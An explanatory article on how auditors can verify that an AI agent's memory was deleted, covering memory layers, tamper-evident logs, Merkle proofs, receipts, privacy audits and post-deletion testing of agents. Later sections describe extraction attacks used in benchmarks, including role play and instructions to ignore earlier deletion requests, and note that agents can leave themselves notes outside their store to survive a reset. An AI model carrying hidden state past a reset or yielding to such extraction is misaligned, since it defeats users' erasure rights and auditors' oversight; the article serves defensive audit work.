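# External verification that AI agent memory has been reset, expired or deleted

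## What agent memory is and what an auditor is asked to confirm

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over several steps, usually by calling tools such as a web browser or a database. Many agents keep information from one session for use in later ones. Users can ask the operator (the party that runs the agent) to erase that information, the operator may promise to remove it after a set time, and governments may one day forbid certain agents to accumulate it. External verification of memory deletion aims to give an outside auditor good grounds to believe that the operator did what it claims. The technical literature calls the operator the prover and the auditor the verifier.

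A simple example illustrates most of the difficulties. On day 0, a user named Alice tells her assistant that her new door code is 74200. The operator's rule is that memories expire after 30 days. On day 31, an auditor wants to know whether the code is gone. Alice and her code come from *Forget the Lineage* by Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), a paper on making deleted agent memory unreadable. The deadline and the auditor are added here.

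### What an agent keeps between sessions

*Always-On Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), describes the conventional agent as one that takes a task, calls its tools, returns an answer and resets, losing whatever it gathered along the way. The survey uses "always-on" only for agents whose behaviour depends on state from before the current task, even if they don't run continuously. For example, a coding assistant is always-on if it still applies a repository's conventions three weeks later.

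Agent memory is information outside the model's weights that remains available to the agent in later sessions. The simplest kind is the verbatim conversation history. Agents also write notes, extract single facts ("Alice's door code is 74200") and summarise whole days or projects. A skill library stores procedures that have worked before so that the agent can reuse them. *Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (2026) describes a design that sorts these memories into two layers. The global layer holds general knowledge, user preferences and habits that apply across tasks, and the workspace layer holds the procedures, conditions and progress of a particular project. Each entry has a label for the object, project and time range it applies to. Ding and colleagues would also include task lists, permissions and saved credentials, since these persist after the session too and can determine what the agent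 does next.

For most of these memories, the system also computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and stores it in a vector index, a data structure for finding texts of similar meaning. Software can recover much of the original text from an embedding, as Ameur and colleagues point out, even though a person can't read it. An embedding of Alice's message is therefore in effect another copy of it.

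Memory in this sense is separate from the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed while the agent runs. It is also separate from the context window, which is the text the model can read in a single call. A stored memory affects the agent only when the surrounding software, often called the scaffold, copies it into that window. The 30-day rule governs the memory store, not the context window or the weights. By day 31, the context window that held Alice's message has long been empty. The weights contain her code only if the operator later trained the model on her conversation, and clearing the memory store would not change them.

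### How a memory layer writes memories from other memories

Developers rarely build the store from scratch. They install a memory layer, a piece of software that sits between the agent and its database, and mem0 is a widely studied open-source example. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, set out its original procedure. When a new pair of messages arrives, usually one from the user and one from the assistant, the software assembles a prompt from three ingredients: a running summary of the whole conversation, a number of recent messages (ten in their experiments), and the new pair. A language model reads the prompt and returns a list of candidate facts. For each candidate the software then fetches the ten most similar memories in the store, and the model picks one of four operations:

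- ADD creates a new memory.
- UPDATE enriches an existing memory with the new information.
- DELETE removes a memory that the new information contradicts.
- NOOP leaves the store as it is.

Deletion in this scheme keeps the store consistent and has little to do with anyone's request to be forgotten. In a variant that stores memories as a graph of people, places and relationships, the software marks an outdated relationship as invalid but keeps it, so that the agent can still reason about the past.

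The company behind the software, also named Mem0, has since dropped the second step. In the method it released in April 2026, a single model call extracts facts and adds them to the store without changing or deleting existing ones. If Alice changed her door code on day 10, the new code would sit beside the old one, and the search function would have to rank the new one higher. Mem0 says it made the change because overwriting sometimes destroyed details of the original fact, and automatic deletions sometimes removed what the agent needed later. This is sensible for answer quality, but it also means that nothing leaves the store unless somebody separately decides to remove it.

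Removal is hard because the model writes new memories while looking at old ones. Ameur and colleagues distinguish source objects, which the agent received (a user message, a tool result, a piece of a document), from derived objects, which the agent wrote itself. The corresponding terms for memory are source record and derived memory. In their test, a small model processed five long conversations from a public benchmark and wrote 967 derived memories from 2,795 turns of dialogue.

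Alice's code spreads in the same way. On the evening of day 0, the agent writes a summary of the day and a separate fact about the door. On day 7, it retrieves the summary and uses it to write an entry in Alice's profile. The model that writes this entry is given only the summary, not Alice's message, but the entry may still contain the code. In the small-model experiment, the exact secret reached a derived memory in 14 of 35 cases. The store now holds a source record and three derived memories, along with their embeddings and any copies that remain in backups and unused parts of the database. The lineage is the record of which memory came from which, in this case from message to summary to profile.

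### Why anyone would limit it

Privacy is the reason for erasing agent memory that has legal force today. Agent memory about a user is personal data, as Ameur and colleagues observe, and users can ask to have it erased. European data-protection law calls this the right to erasure. Operators also have their own reasons to clear memory. Ding and colleagues list several ways old state does harm: a stale memory overrides fresh evidence because nothing marks it as out of date, a private memory leaks to another user, or an attacker plants a false memory in one session and it takes effect weeks later. Filtering the current prompt fixes none of these problems, because the fault is in the stored memory.

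Another reason comes from proposals to restrict AI systems that keep learning after release. An agent can adapt by accumulating notes and procedures while its weights stay unchanged. After six months, it may behave quite differently from the agent that evaluators tested. Someone who wants the running agent to stay the same as the tested one would therefore want its memory limited or periodically reset.

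The texts of such proposals do not go that far. The website If Anyone Builds It carries a draft international treaty against the development of superintelligence. *Article II* defines training as methods that update a model's parameters, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An agent that improves by saving notes updates no parameters, so on a plain reading it is not training. *Article VIII* restricts research into better methods of creating frontier models where these would improve capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. A government could perhaps stretch that to cover research on memory systems, but the rule would still apply only to what researchers do, not to what a running agent retains. Neither provision limits agent memory or gives a way to check such a limit.

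The *Direct Institutional Plan* from ControlAI, a campaign organisation, calls for a ban on precursors of superintelligence, such as automated AI research. It would also require companies to demonstrate, before they run an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. Such a demonstration applies to the agent as it was on the day of the test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* focuses on systems that can modify their own behaviour, and its organisers acknowledge that there is no consensus on how these systems should be overseen.

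The closest thing to a memory rule is in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper on how rival states could check each other's data centres. Its sample rules would require developers to register their models, their scaffolds and everything else they use at inference with cryptographic commitments, which are short fingerprints that fix the content of a file without revealing it. Only approved systems could then run. If "everything else" includes the agent's memory, each saved skill changes the registered system. But the sample rules don't specify how much an agent may retain or when its memory must be cleared. A memory limit for AI safety therefore remains a prospect, and whoever drafts one will also have to supply a way to check compliance.

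### Reset, expiry and deletion

Reset, expiry and deletion are different acts, though software vendors use the terms inconsistently. A reset clears all of an agent's memory at once. Expiry removes each memory automatically after a set time. Deletion removes a particular memory, usually on request. Any of the three may be only logical, meaning that the system marks a record as gone and stops returning it but leaves its bytes in storage.

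For example, Mem0 lets developers attach an expiry date to a memory, after which search skips it. Mem0 warns them that "Expiration hides a memory, it does not delete it." Anyone who requests the memory by its identifier still gets it, and clearing the date makes it searchable again. Memories have no expiry date by default, and if the software cannot parse a date, it treats the memory as unexpired. Mem0 recommends using expiry as a soft step in a retention policy, followed by a scheduled deletion. An operator who set Alice's memories to expire on day 30 but forgot to schedule the deletion would see no sign of the mistake on day 31, because a search for the door code would return nothing.

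OpenSearch, an open-source search system with its own agent-memory feature, deletes memories past their age limit using a background job that runs every 24 hours by default. Until the job runs, searches still return them. OpenSearch measures age from the last update, and each addition to a session renews the session's date, so an active conversation can remain stored past the age limit.

The phrase "expire after 30 days" is ambiguous about when the 30 days begin. In Alice's case, the profile entry containing the door code was created on day 7. If the 30 days are counted separately for each memory, the entry may lawfully remain until day 37. If they are counted from when Alice spoke, the entry should have been deleted along with the message. An auditor has to settle which reading applies before looking at any evidence, because the operator has complied under the first but not the second.

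### Three claims an operator can make

The narrow claim is that *this record is gone*. It covers one identifiable item, Alice's message of day 0, and does not cover the summary, the fact or the profile. Most delete functions support, at best, a claim this narrow.

A larger claim is that *everything derived from the forgotten item is also gone*. Ameur and colleagues define this precisely using the lineage closure, which is the set of forgotten items plus every object descended from at least one of them, through any number of steps. For Alice's message, the closure comprises the message, the summary, the fact and the profile entry. The claim depends on complete ancestry records, because a summary that contains the code will be missing from the recorded closure if nobody noted its origin. The closure also excludes independent repetitions. If Alice mentioned the code again in another message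 on day 12, forgetting the first message and all its descendants would not remove the code from memory.

An operator can also claim that *the agent carried nothing across the boundary*. Operators make this claim when they say an agent has been reset, and a rule against learning after deployment would require it. The auditor must be satisfied that no information of any kind from before the reset can influence the agent afterwards, whether it is a door code, a forgotten skill file or an open task list. This includes any note the agent left for itself in an outside system, such as a shared document or a calendar, that it can read again.

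The last of these does not include the others. An operator can start a fresh agent with an empty store, so that nothing carries over, while last month's backup still contains Alice's message. Alice will care about that backup, though a regulator who worries only about what the agent can do may not.

### Three kinds of operator

How much proof the auditor needs depends on whom the auditor is dealing with.

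A *careless* operator tries to comply but makes mistakes. It relies on an expiry date that only hides the record, or it deletes the message without knowing that the profile entry exists. It isn't trying to deceive anyone, so it will answer questions truthfully and hand over its database, and an auditor who knows where to look will find the code.

Another operator is *honest now but later breached or compelled*. It deletes in good faith on day 30, but in month six a thief takes the server or a court orders disclosure. Ameur and colleagues build their security definition around this situation. Their adversary can watch the storage from the beginning, including backups and deleted files, but learns the system's secret keys only after the deletion, when it also obtains everything that is left. The test is whether that adversary could then read the code, regardless of the operator's honesty.

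The *covertly cheating* operator deliberately keeps a copy and wants nobody to know. The data may have commercial value, or the accumulated skills may make its agent better than its rivals'. Cankaya assumes the strongest opponent of this kind, a government acting together with all its domestic companies, and borrows the idea of a covert adversary from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Such an adversary cheats only if the chance of exposure is small enough. Cheating is not worthwhile when the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. With a one per cent chance of detection, the penalty has to be more than a hundred times the gain. A check that catches cheats only part of the time can therefore still deter them if they face it often and the penalty is severe.

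In practice the auditor will not know which operators are cheating. If the code turns up on day 31, a cheat will say that the deletion job failed, which does happen. Cankaya writes that treaties face the same problem, because deterrence weakens if cheats can plausibly blame a malfunction, but treating every software fault as a violation makes the agreement collapse under false alarms. He recommends that the parties prepare by testing the system to learn its usual faults and agreeing on a procedure of escalating disclosure that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

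### Why questions alone cannot rule out a hidden copy

Suppose an auditor visits two operators on day 31. One has erased every trace of Alice's code. The other copied the whole memory store to a drive in another building on day 29, then erased every trace from its live system, and keeps the drive unplugged during the visit. The auditor asks each assistant for the door code, tries indirect questions, searches the database and reads the logs. Because the two live systems contain the same data and run the same software, they respond in the same way, or with the same probabilities where chance is involved. Any test that clears the honest operator also clears the cheat, and more questions would not tell them apart, because the drive isn't used to produce the answers.

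The same reasoning applies to any method that consists only of requests and replies. An honest operator composes its replies from whatever is left after the deletion. A cheating operator has the same material plus the copy, and can give the same replies by ignoring the copy. Questioning can therefore show that a deletion failed, but not that it succeeded. If the assistant recites 74200 and Alice has not mentioned the code again, the deletion failed. If it does not recite the code, the auditor has some evidence that the operator was not careless, but almost none that it did not cheat deliberately. Random sampling has the same limit. Cankaya proposes that inspectors sample records the operator committed to earlier, which works well for what is in those records. He adds separate defences against hidden workloads because a sample cannot include what nobody recorded.

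The argument rests on two assumptions, and an auditor can try to remove either. The first is that the operator controls everything that produces the evidence. A component that the operator cannot alter, such as a chip that protects the encryption keys or a log held by another party, breaks that assumption, provided that the auditor has good reason to trust the component. The second is that the operator had somewhere to put the copy. If the auditor can establish limits on how much the machine can store and what it can send out, there may be no room for a copy and no way to have sent it elsewhere. Timing matters in both cases, because a trusted chip or a monitored cable that the auditor brings on day 31 cannot rule out a copy the operator made on day 29. Ameur and colleagues count copies made before the deletion request among the limits that no storage scheme can remove.

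There are five views on what should count as evidence. The first is that tamper-evident logs, signed deletion receipts and ordinary audits give enough assurance for most purposes. The second favours behavioural testing, in which the agent is tested after the deletion for any influence of the door code on its answers and actions. The third favours key destruction, in which the operator encrypts memories from the start and later destroys the keys, making every encrypted copy unreadable. The fourth favours attested hardware, which confines the memory to a protected area of a processor. The processor signs a statement of the software it is running so that the auditor can check that this software keeps nothing. The fifth and most demanding view is that only overwriting under challenge is enough. The operator must fill the machine's entire memory with data that the auditor prescribes, leaving no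 space in which the door code could survive.

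## The view that logs, receipts and audits are enough

Regulators already check compliance with many legal duties by reading records. The least demanding view is that they can check the deletion of agent memory the same way. The operator logs what happens to each memory, signs a receipt when it deletes one, and lets an auditor examine the logs and receipts.

European law already works on this assumption. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that decides how personal data are used (a controller) must comply with the rules and be able to demonstrate that it does. The European Data Protection Board, through which Europe's data-protection authorities coordinate their work, advises controllers in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) to verify that an erasure took place and to be able to prove it. The best practices it lists include software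 that automatically generates a record as proof of deletion.

Records also need no new hardware, because agent memory usually sits in a database or a set of files, and software can log access to either. A log covers the months between an auditor's visits, which matters if the visits are annual and memories expire every 30 days. Records are most useful for catching careless operators, who have no reason to falsify them. They also make cheating somewhat riskier, because a dishonest operator has to forge entries or sign a false statement, perhaps with the help of employees who may later talk.

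### From an access log to a hash chain

An access log is a file to which software adds an entry whenever someone reads, writes or deletes a record. Each entry gives the time, the account responsible, the record concerned and the outcome. A good log of Alice's door code might contain these eight entries by the end of day 30:

| Entry | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Write memory 1 (Alice's message) |
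| 2 | 0 | Write memory 2 (summary), from memory 1 |
| 3 | 0 | Write memory 3 (fact), from memory 1 |
| 4 | 7 | Read memory 2 |
| 5 | 7 | Write memory 4 (profile entry), from memory 2 |
| 6 | 30 | Delete memory 1 |
| 7 | 30 | Delete memory 2 |
| 8 | 30 | Delete memory 3 |

An auditor who reads this log on day 31 sees that four memories were written and only three were deleted, leaving the profile entry. The operator has broken the rule, unless it gives each memory its own 30 days. The auditor can find this out without searching for the code because the log records which memory each one came from.

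The entries identify memories by number because a log that quoted them would be another copy of the door code. A hash of the code, a short fingerprint that software computes from it, would not be safe either, because a five-digit code has only 100,000 possible values and anyone could hash them all and look for a match. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with its own memory system, keeps an audit ledger that stores identity, order, action and outcome codes but never prompts, message bodies, arguments or filenames, so an auditor cannot tell from it what a memory contained.

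An ordinary log is easy to edit. On the morning of day 31, the operator could delete the profile entry and add a ninth line dated day 30. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a 256-bit fingerprint. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, a small change gives a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

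*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a format of this kind for agent sessions. For each row of the log, the software joins seven fields into one string: the row number, the session, the type of action, the tool, the cost, the time and the hash of the previous row. It then hashes the string. Because each hash depends on the one before, changing row 6 changes its hash, which no longer matches the one stored in row 7, and so on to the end. Removing, inserting or reordering rows in the middle breaks the chain in the same way.

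A hash chain stops an outsider from tampering with the log, but it doesn't stop the operator. The operator can change row 6 and recompute every later hash to produce a valid chain, or cut rows off the end without breaking any link. Stone's format allows an optional digital signature over the whole chain, but an operator who runs the agent usually holds the signing key too. The remedy is to give the latest hash to someone else. If the operator sends it to the auditor every evening, a line that the operator adds the next morning and backdates to day 30 will not fit the hash the auditor received.

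A hash chain also protects only the fields it covers. In Stone's format, the row hash omits an action's inputs, outputs and error message, which are the details that most need protection in an audit of deletion. An operator could change "delete memory 3" to "delete memory 4", or erase the error from a failed deletion, and the chain would still verify.

Stone's document is an Internet-Draft that he submitted as an individual, although its full title includes the word "Standard". Anyone can submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and submission gives the draft no official standing.

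### How a Merkle tree proves that an entry is in the log

Checking a hash chain means reading the log row by row. That is practical for eight entries, but a large operator's log may have billions, most of them about other people. A Merkle tree lets the operator prove that one entry is in the log without disclosing the rest.

The software first hashes each of Alice's eight entries, which gives h1 to h8. It then hashes these in pairs, so that h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 joined, and likewise for h34, h56 and h78. It hashes those four in pairs to get h1234 and h5678, then hashes that pair to get a single value, the root. The operator gives the root to the auditor or publishes it.

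Suppose Alice wants proof that the log contains entry 6, the deletion of her message. The operator sends her the entry and three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. She then does the following:

1. She hashes entry 6 to get h6.
2. She hashes h5 and h6 together to get h56.
3. She hashes h56 and h78 together to get h5678.
4. She hashes h1234 and h5678 together and compares the result with the published root.

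If the two match, entry 6 was in the log when the operator computed the root. To fake the proof, the operator would have to find different data with the same hash, which is infeasible. Alice learns only the hashes of the other seven entries.

Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of n entries therefore needs about log₂ n hashes, which is 20 for a million entries and 30 for a billion. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof for a million entries is 640 bytes. In Stone's format, the fingerprint of a session is a hash of all its row hashes joined together. To check one row of a million against it, an auditor would need all million row hashes, or at least 32 megabytes. Stone describes his chain as a simplified linear variant of the Merkle logs in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites.

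The auditor can also use the tree to check whether the operator has changed earlier entries. Suppose the auditor saved the root, h1234, when the log had only four entries. On day 31 the operator supplies h5678, and the auditor hashes the two together. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. This check works only if the operator gives everyone the same root, so auditors and users should compare the roots they receive.

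There is no equally short proof that an entry is missing. The auditor still has to read the whole log to establish that it contains no fifth copy of the code, or no deletion of the profile entry.

### What a log proves, and when it can be complete

An auditor who holds an earlier root can conclude that the operator had recorded an event by the time it computed that root, and that nobody has altered or reordered the entries since. The auditor cannot tell from the root whether the event took place. Stone acknowledges that a malicious agent could invent actions and still produce a valid chain, and that the agent itself supplies the times in the log. He suggests adding time stamps from a trusted outside service.

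The log also cannot prove that nothing else happened. If the cheating operator copied the memory files directly from the disk on day 29, the log has no entry for it. The eight entries are still true, and the chain and the tree both verify. In the abstract, Stone promises proof that "every action in an agent session is accounted for", but this holds only for actions that the software recorded. OpenClaw's documentation includes a more cautious warning that "absence of a row proves nothing".

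Queries to OpenClaw's ledger also return at most the last 30 days. If Alice's assistant ran on OpenClaw and the ledger had recorded her message on day 0, an auditor who arrived on day 31 could not retrieve the entry. Operators can export diagnostic data to a separate monitoring system, but OpenClaw warns that full queues, sampling and shutdowns can lose some of it. An operator that wants to use logs as evidence has to keep them longer than the memories they describe.

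A log can be complete only if every access to the memory must pass through one controlled point, which records the request before it releases any data. Security engineers call this complete mediation. In Alice's case, the memory might sit in a database that accepts connections only from a gateway program. The agent, the nightly backup job and the operator's own administrators would all have to go through the gateway. If an administrator can log in to the database directly, or copy the disk it is stored on, the gateway's log may be missing an unknown number of accesses.

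OpenClaw's default memory system does not meet this condition. It stores memories as text files with an index beside them. When it forms long-term memories automatically, a gate drops material from untrusted sources, but a tool with the necessary access can still write to the files directly. OpenClaw's records label a decision "enforced" only when the gate governed the action.

Even with complete mediation, two gaps remain. First, the log does not track data after they leave the gateway. If the cheating operator had made its copy through the gateway on day 29, the log would show one account reading the entire store. The auditor could then ask where the data went, but the log would not show where. Second, the operator installed the gateway's software and could have modified it to skip certain requests. OpenClaw's developers have published formal models of their riskiest authorisation and isolation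 paths, but they stress that these check the design, not the code. Closing this second gap requires outside evidence of what the machine is running, such as attested hardware backed by public logs of approved software.

### Deletion receipts

A deletion receipt is a system's signed statement that it has deleted a given item. The signature shows which key signed the statement and that nobody has changed the wording since, but it doesn't show whether the statement is true. An operator can sign a receipt for Alice's message and still keep the message, because signing requires only the key and the text of the receipt.

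Receipts can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. *The forget tool*, a manual page for a small memory program, documents a reply with three fields: a success flag, the memory's number and the word "Forgotten". By default, the tool only hides the row from searches and leaves it in the database. It removes the row only if the caller asks for a hard delete, and the reply doesn't show which of the two happened. A signature would show that the reply was authentic but wouldn't add this missing information.

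A useful receipt would make each claim specific enough for an auditor to test and possibly disprove. It would list every memory it covers, including derived ones, and state whether the system removed or only hid them. It would also name the stores and backups it applies to and give the date the last backup expires. It could include the Merkle proof that the deletion is in the log. If the code surfaces in month six, an operator that signed such a receipt cannot claim that it meant only the live database.

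OpenClaw's deletion command, `memory forget`, shows how much such a receipt would have to specify. The *Memory provenance plan* (2026), the design behind the command, which OpenClaw's developers accepted in August 2026, aimed to let operators purge everything derived from a given session or person in a way that others could audit afterwards. The command uses the recorded lineage to find memories from the selected sessions. It removes the entries it can attribute to them, exact quotations in the agent's diary, the index rows and embeddings, and certain backups. It also records that the sessions are forgotten, so that later automatic processing does not bring the memories back.

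OpenClaw's *Memory provenance* warns that the command does not delete the original session transcripts, every freeform edit to the memory files, or copies outside the stores it scans. Paraphrases that the software did not track need a separate review, as do other agents' stores and exports. In Alice's case, the command might remove the fact and the summary but leave the transcript they came from, which contains her message. OpenClaw states that the command is not a general guarantee of erasure and that nobody should treat it as proof of regulatory compliance. A receipt that repeated these limits would be more useful to an auditor than one that reported success.

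### How documentary checks of erasure have fared

The largest recent test of this approach ran throughout 2025, when 32 European data-protection authorities examined how controllers handle the right to erasure. It did not concern AI agents, but the controllers faced the same task of finding and removing one person's data. In total, 764 controllers answered a common questionnaire. Nine authorities opened or continued formal investigations, and the other 23 began with fact-finding.

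Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average", and a few rated it as high. Most of the weaknesses they found were typical of careless operators. Seventeen authorities reported controllers whose procedures for erasure requests were missing, incomplete or rarely reviewed. Some controllers could not locate all the data that a request covered. One believed that personal data in emails were out of scope by default, and others kept data in their internal systems after users deleted an account or an app. Half of the authorities had concerns about backups, which many controllers excluded from erasure without giving a reason. Some controllers claimed to anonymise data instead of deleting them but only masked part of each record or replaced the names.

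An operator of AI agents could make every one of these mistakes, and the authorities found them with little more than written questions. This is good evidence that documentary checks catch carelessness, but much weaker evidence of how much non-compliance exists. The authorities contacted 7,943 controllers, and about one in ten replied. The EDPB suggests several reasons for the low response, including fear of an investigation and having no procedure to describe. Only some authorities asked for internal documents to compare with the answers. A controller that secretly kept data could easily have filled in the questionnaire.

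Most of the controllers had also received no erasure requests in the previous two years, so their answers often described what they would do if one arrived. One of the best practices in the report addresses this lack of experience. Some controllers send their own staff fake requests to see whether they follow the procedure. An auditor of agent memory could adapt the idea by planting a made-up fact, requesting its deletion and following it through the log.

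Penalties have usually depended on complaints. The Finnish authority fined a parking-enforcement company 75,000 euros for failings that included keeping data it no longer needed, and a court later reduced it to 70,000. The Dutch authority fined another company 6,000 euros for ignoring requests. The GDPR allows far higher fines, up to 20 million euros or four per cent of worldwide turnover. But Alice can complain only if she notices a problem, and she won't notice a profile entry that her assistant never mentions. Audits that don't depend on complaints would make detection more likely.

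The tools also lag behind the recommendations. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works on persistent agents and found that research focuses more on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on governing or discarding it.

### Who the outside auditors might be

Two American states passed laws in 2026 that are relevant to who could carry out such audits. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that its independent audit requirement sets it apart from the laws of California and New York. Cooley, another law firm, describes the change in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that the process works.

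From 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenues above 500 million dollars to hire a third-party auditor every year. The auditor must check the company's compliance with the law's main safety duties and assess its internal controls. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience of working with specialists in the safety of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose systems. Both specialist firms and accountants who bring in technical staff could therefore qualify.

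The Act's definitions and its provisions on safety frameworks, audits and incident reports do not mention agent memory. They do protect model weights, but the Act defines these as parameters adjusted through training, which excludes saved notes and skills. However, each company must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the auditor checks whether it does. If a company promised in its framework to reset its agents every 30 days, that promise would be subject to audit, and the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework.

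To protect trade secrets and security, the company may restrict an auditor of its logs from taking notes or from copying and retaining materials. An auditor who cannot keep even a log's 64-character Merkle root cannot check next year whether the company has rewritten this year's log. The parties would have to agree on an exception, or the company could publish the root.

California's AB 1405, which became law in September, regulates AI auditors but does not require any audits. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may offer a "covered AI audit", an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not assess their own work, or any area for which they had material responsibility at the same company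 in the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their own professional standards, so established accounting firms are obvious candidates to do these audits.

AB 1405 does not mention agent memory either. But California's privacy law gives consumers a right to have personal information deleted, and AB 1405 would arguably cover an audit of the controls an AI operator uses to comply. If so, the auditor's report would have to describe any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access available. In Alice's case, an auditor who had seen only the gateway's log would have to state that administrators could reach the database without going through the gateway.

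## The view that the agent itself should be tested after the deletion

A log can be accurate about every deletion it lists and still omit the profile entry that holds Alice's door code. Supporters of behavioural testing therefore want the auditor to test the assistant itself. After the deadline, the auditor opens a new session, asks for the code in several ways, and sets tasks in which it would be useful.

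Alice mainly cares whether the assistant can still tell somebody how to open her door, and this test measures that directly. It also covers derived memories without lineage records, because the auditor doesn't need to know which summary contains the code. The test requires only query access, meaning an account and the ability to send messages. An outsider can therefore run it without the operator's cooperation and without its database, source code or keys, which isn't possible under any of the other four views.

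### Comparing an agent that held a secret with one that never did

When an agent correctly answers a question about deleted information, the auditor has to rule out a lucky guess. To do this, *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents for each made-up secret, with the same model, settings and background records. One received a message containing the secret and wrote a summary of its memory, and the software then deleted the message. The other went through the same steps with a neutral message. Both then answered one question of the form "What is my project code?" with access only to the memory left after the deletion. The paper counted a recovery only if the answer matched the secret character for character.

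The main model tested was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. It recovered the secret in 68 per cent of 200 cases, and in 64 per cent of another 200 that used new types of secret and new wording. The agents that had never received the secret did not recover it in any case in either set. The deletion had removed the original message as specified, but the summary still contained the message's text.

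This happened partly because the researchers made the summary by joining the stored messages word for word and put the whole memory into the model's prompt. The two-thirds figure therefore doesn't estimate how often real products leak, but it shows that one plain question usually exposes a surviving copy. With a simpler memory that had no summary, the same deletion left nothing to recover.

A further experiment also removed the intact copy. Each secret now had three parts (a region, a word and a number), and the memory held each part in a separate entry, with a public rule for joining them. None of the 1,248 memory states given to the models contained the complete secret. Qwen and two other small open models, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-medium, still reconstructed it exactly in 62 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the set of secrets. In Alice's case, one note might record that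 her code starts with 742 and another that it ends in 00. An auditor who searched the database for 74200 would find nothing, but the assistant could still give the code.

When the researchers left out the number, no model recovered a complete secret, but every model included the region and the word in at least 66 per cent of its replies. A test that counts only complete recoveries would score this as zero. But if an assistant revealed three of the five digits in Alice's code, a burglar would have 100 codes to try instead of 100,000.

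### How the scoring can hide a disclosure

Saleh and colleagues also found that their own scoring could miss a leak. Their prompt asked the model to put its answer inside a nested field, but the scoring program read a different field. Mistral and Phi-3 therefore scored zero, although their replies contained the complete secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases. Correcting the requested format raised their scores to 72 and 75 per cent but lowered Qwen's from 70 to 62 per cent, so format can distort results in either direction.

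An auditor should therefore keep every reply in full and search it for the secret. The researchers had not kept the replies from their earliest runs with Mistral and Phi-3, so they could not tell afterwards whether those zeros were missed disclosures. Even a search of the full text would miss a code that the assistant spelled out in words.

Questioning can also change what the agent remembers. In one comparison, the researchers either let Qwen save a recovered secret back into its memory or prevented it. In a fresh session, Qwen then gave the secret in 76 of 76 cases when it had been saved and in 64 of 76 when it had not. The other two models showed little or no effect. An auditor who asks "Is the code 74200?" may therefore add that code to the agent's memory, where the next audit will find it.

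### When a user simply asks the agent to forget

Many users would tell an assistant to forget something and expect it to comply, without ever looking for a delete function. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do comply, using a benchmark called BEMULA. It consists of 50 long synthetic dialogues containing 135 requests to forget, with 1,742 test questions. Some requests concern a single fact. Others cover a whole category such as finances, everything from a certain month, or a conclusion that the user never stated but the agent could infer.

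Each dialogue has a control version with small talk in place of the requests. The control reveals whether the system had stored the information at all, because a system that never remembered Alice's code would otherwise appear to forget it perfectly. A request passed only if the system met all of these conditions:

- It knew the fact in the control version.
- After the request, it reported that the information was unavailable, or gave the new value if the user had supplied one.
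- It did not reveal the fact under five kinds of attack, including role play, yes-or-no guesses and instructions to ignore earlier deletion requests.
- It could still learn a new fact of the same type.
- It still answered three questions about facts that nobody had asked it to forget.

The researchers tested six memory systems: Mem0, A-MEM, LangMem, LightMem, SimpleMem and a basic store that retrieves past messages by similarity. They also tested a model that had the whole conversation in its prompt. The underlying models were GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3-32B, though not in every combination. LangMem with DeepSeek did best, passing two of 135 requests (1.5 per cent). Most combinations passed none.

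The pass mark partly explains this. Each request comes with about 12 questions on average, plus the three about unrelated facts. A system that answered each of 15 questions correctly 90 per cent of the time would pass only about 21 per cent of requests if its errors were independent. But the separate scores are also poor, as no memory system passed more than 41 per cent of the direct questions about forgotten facts or resisted more than 36 per cent of the attacks.

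The failures occurred because Xie and colleagues sent each request to forget as an ordinary chat message and never called a system's delete function. The basic store, LightMem and SimpleMem also had no way to remove anything during a conversation. The result is strong evidence that telling these agents to forget doesn't work, but it doesn't show how well their delete functions work.

With DeepSeek, the model that had the whole conversation in its prompt failed 81 questions about unrelated facts, and in 66 of them it gave a blanket reply that it didn't have the information. An auditor who asked only about the door code would have mistaken this refusal for successful deletion. An assistant that gives the new value of a changed fact may also still have the old one. Suppose Alice changes her code and asks the assistant to remember only the new one. With the two stronger models, every system gave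 the new value at least 61.9 per cent of the time, but none resisted more than 30.5 per cent of attempts to extract the old one.

### Memories that the agent holds but does not reveal

An agent can also fail to mention a memory it still holds because its search misses the right entries. In *MEMCUT*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much memory this hides. They designed 456 secrets by hand and placed them in fictional histories of work and family life, averaging 2,893 messages each. For every secret, they marked the message that stated it and the ordinary messages, about eight on average, that implied it when combined. In one example, the secret is that a company has hired a firm owned by its chief financial officer's wife. A contract names the firm, a filing names its owner, a dinner invitation identifies her husband, and a staff list gives his job. Alice might reveal her code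 in a similar way, by saying that it is her parents' postcode and giving their address on another day.

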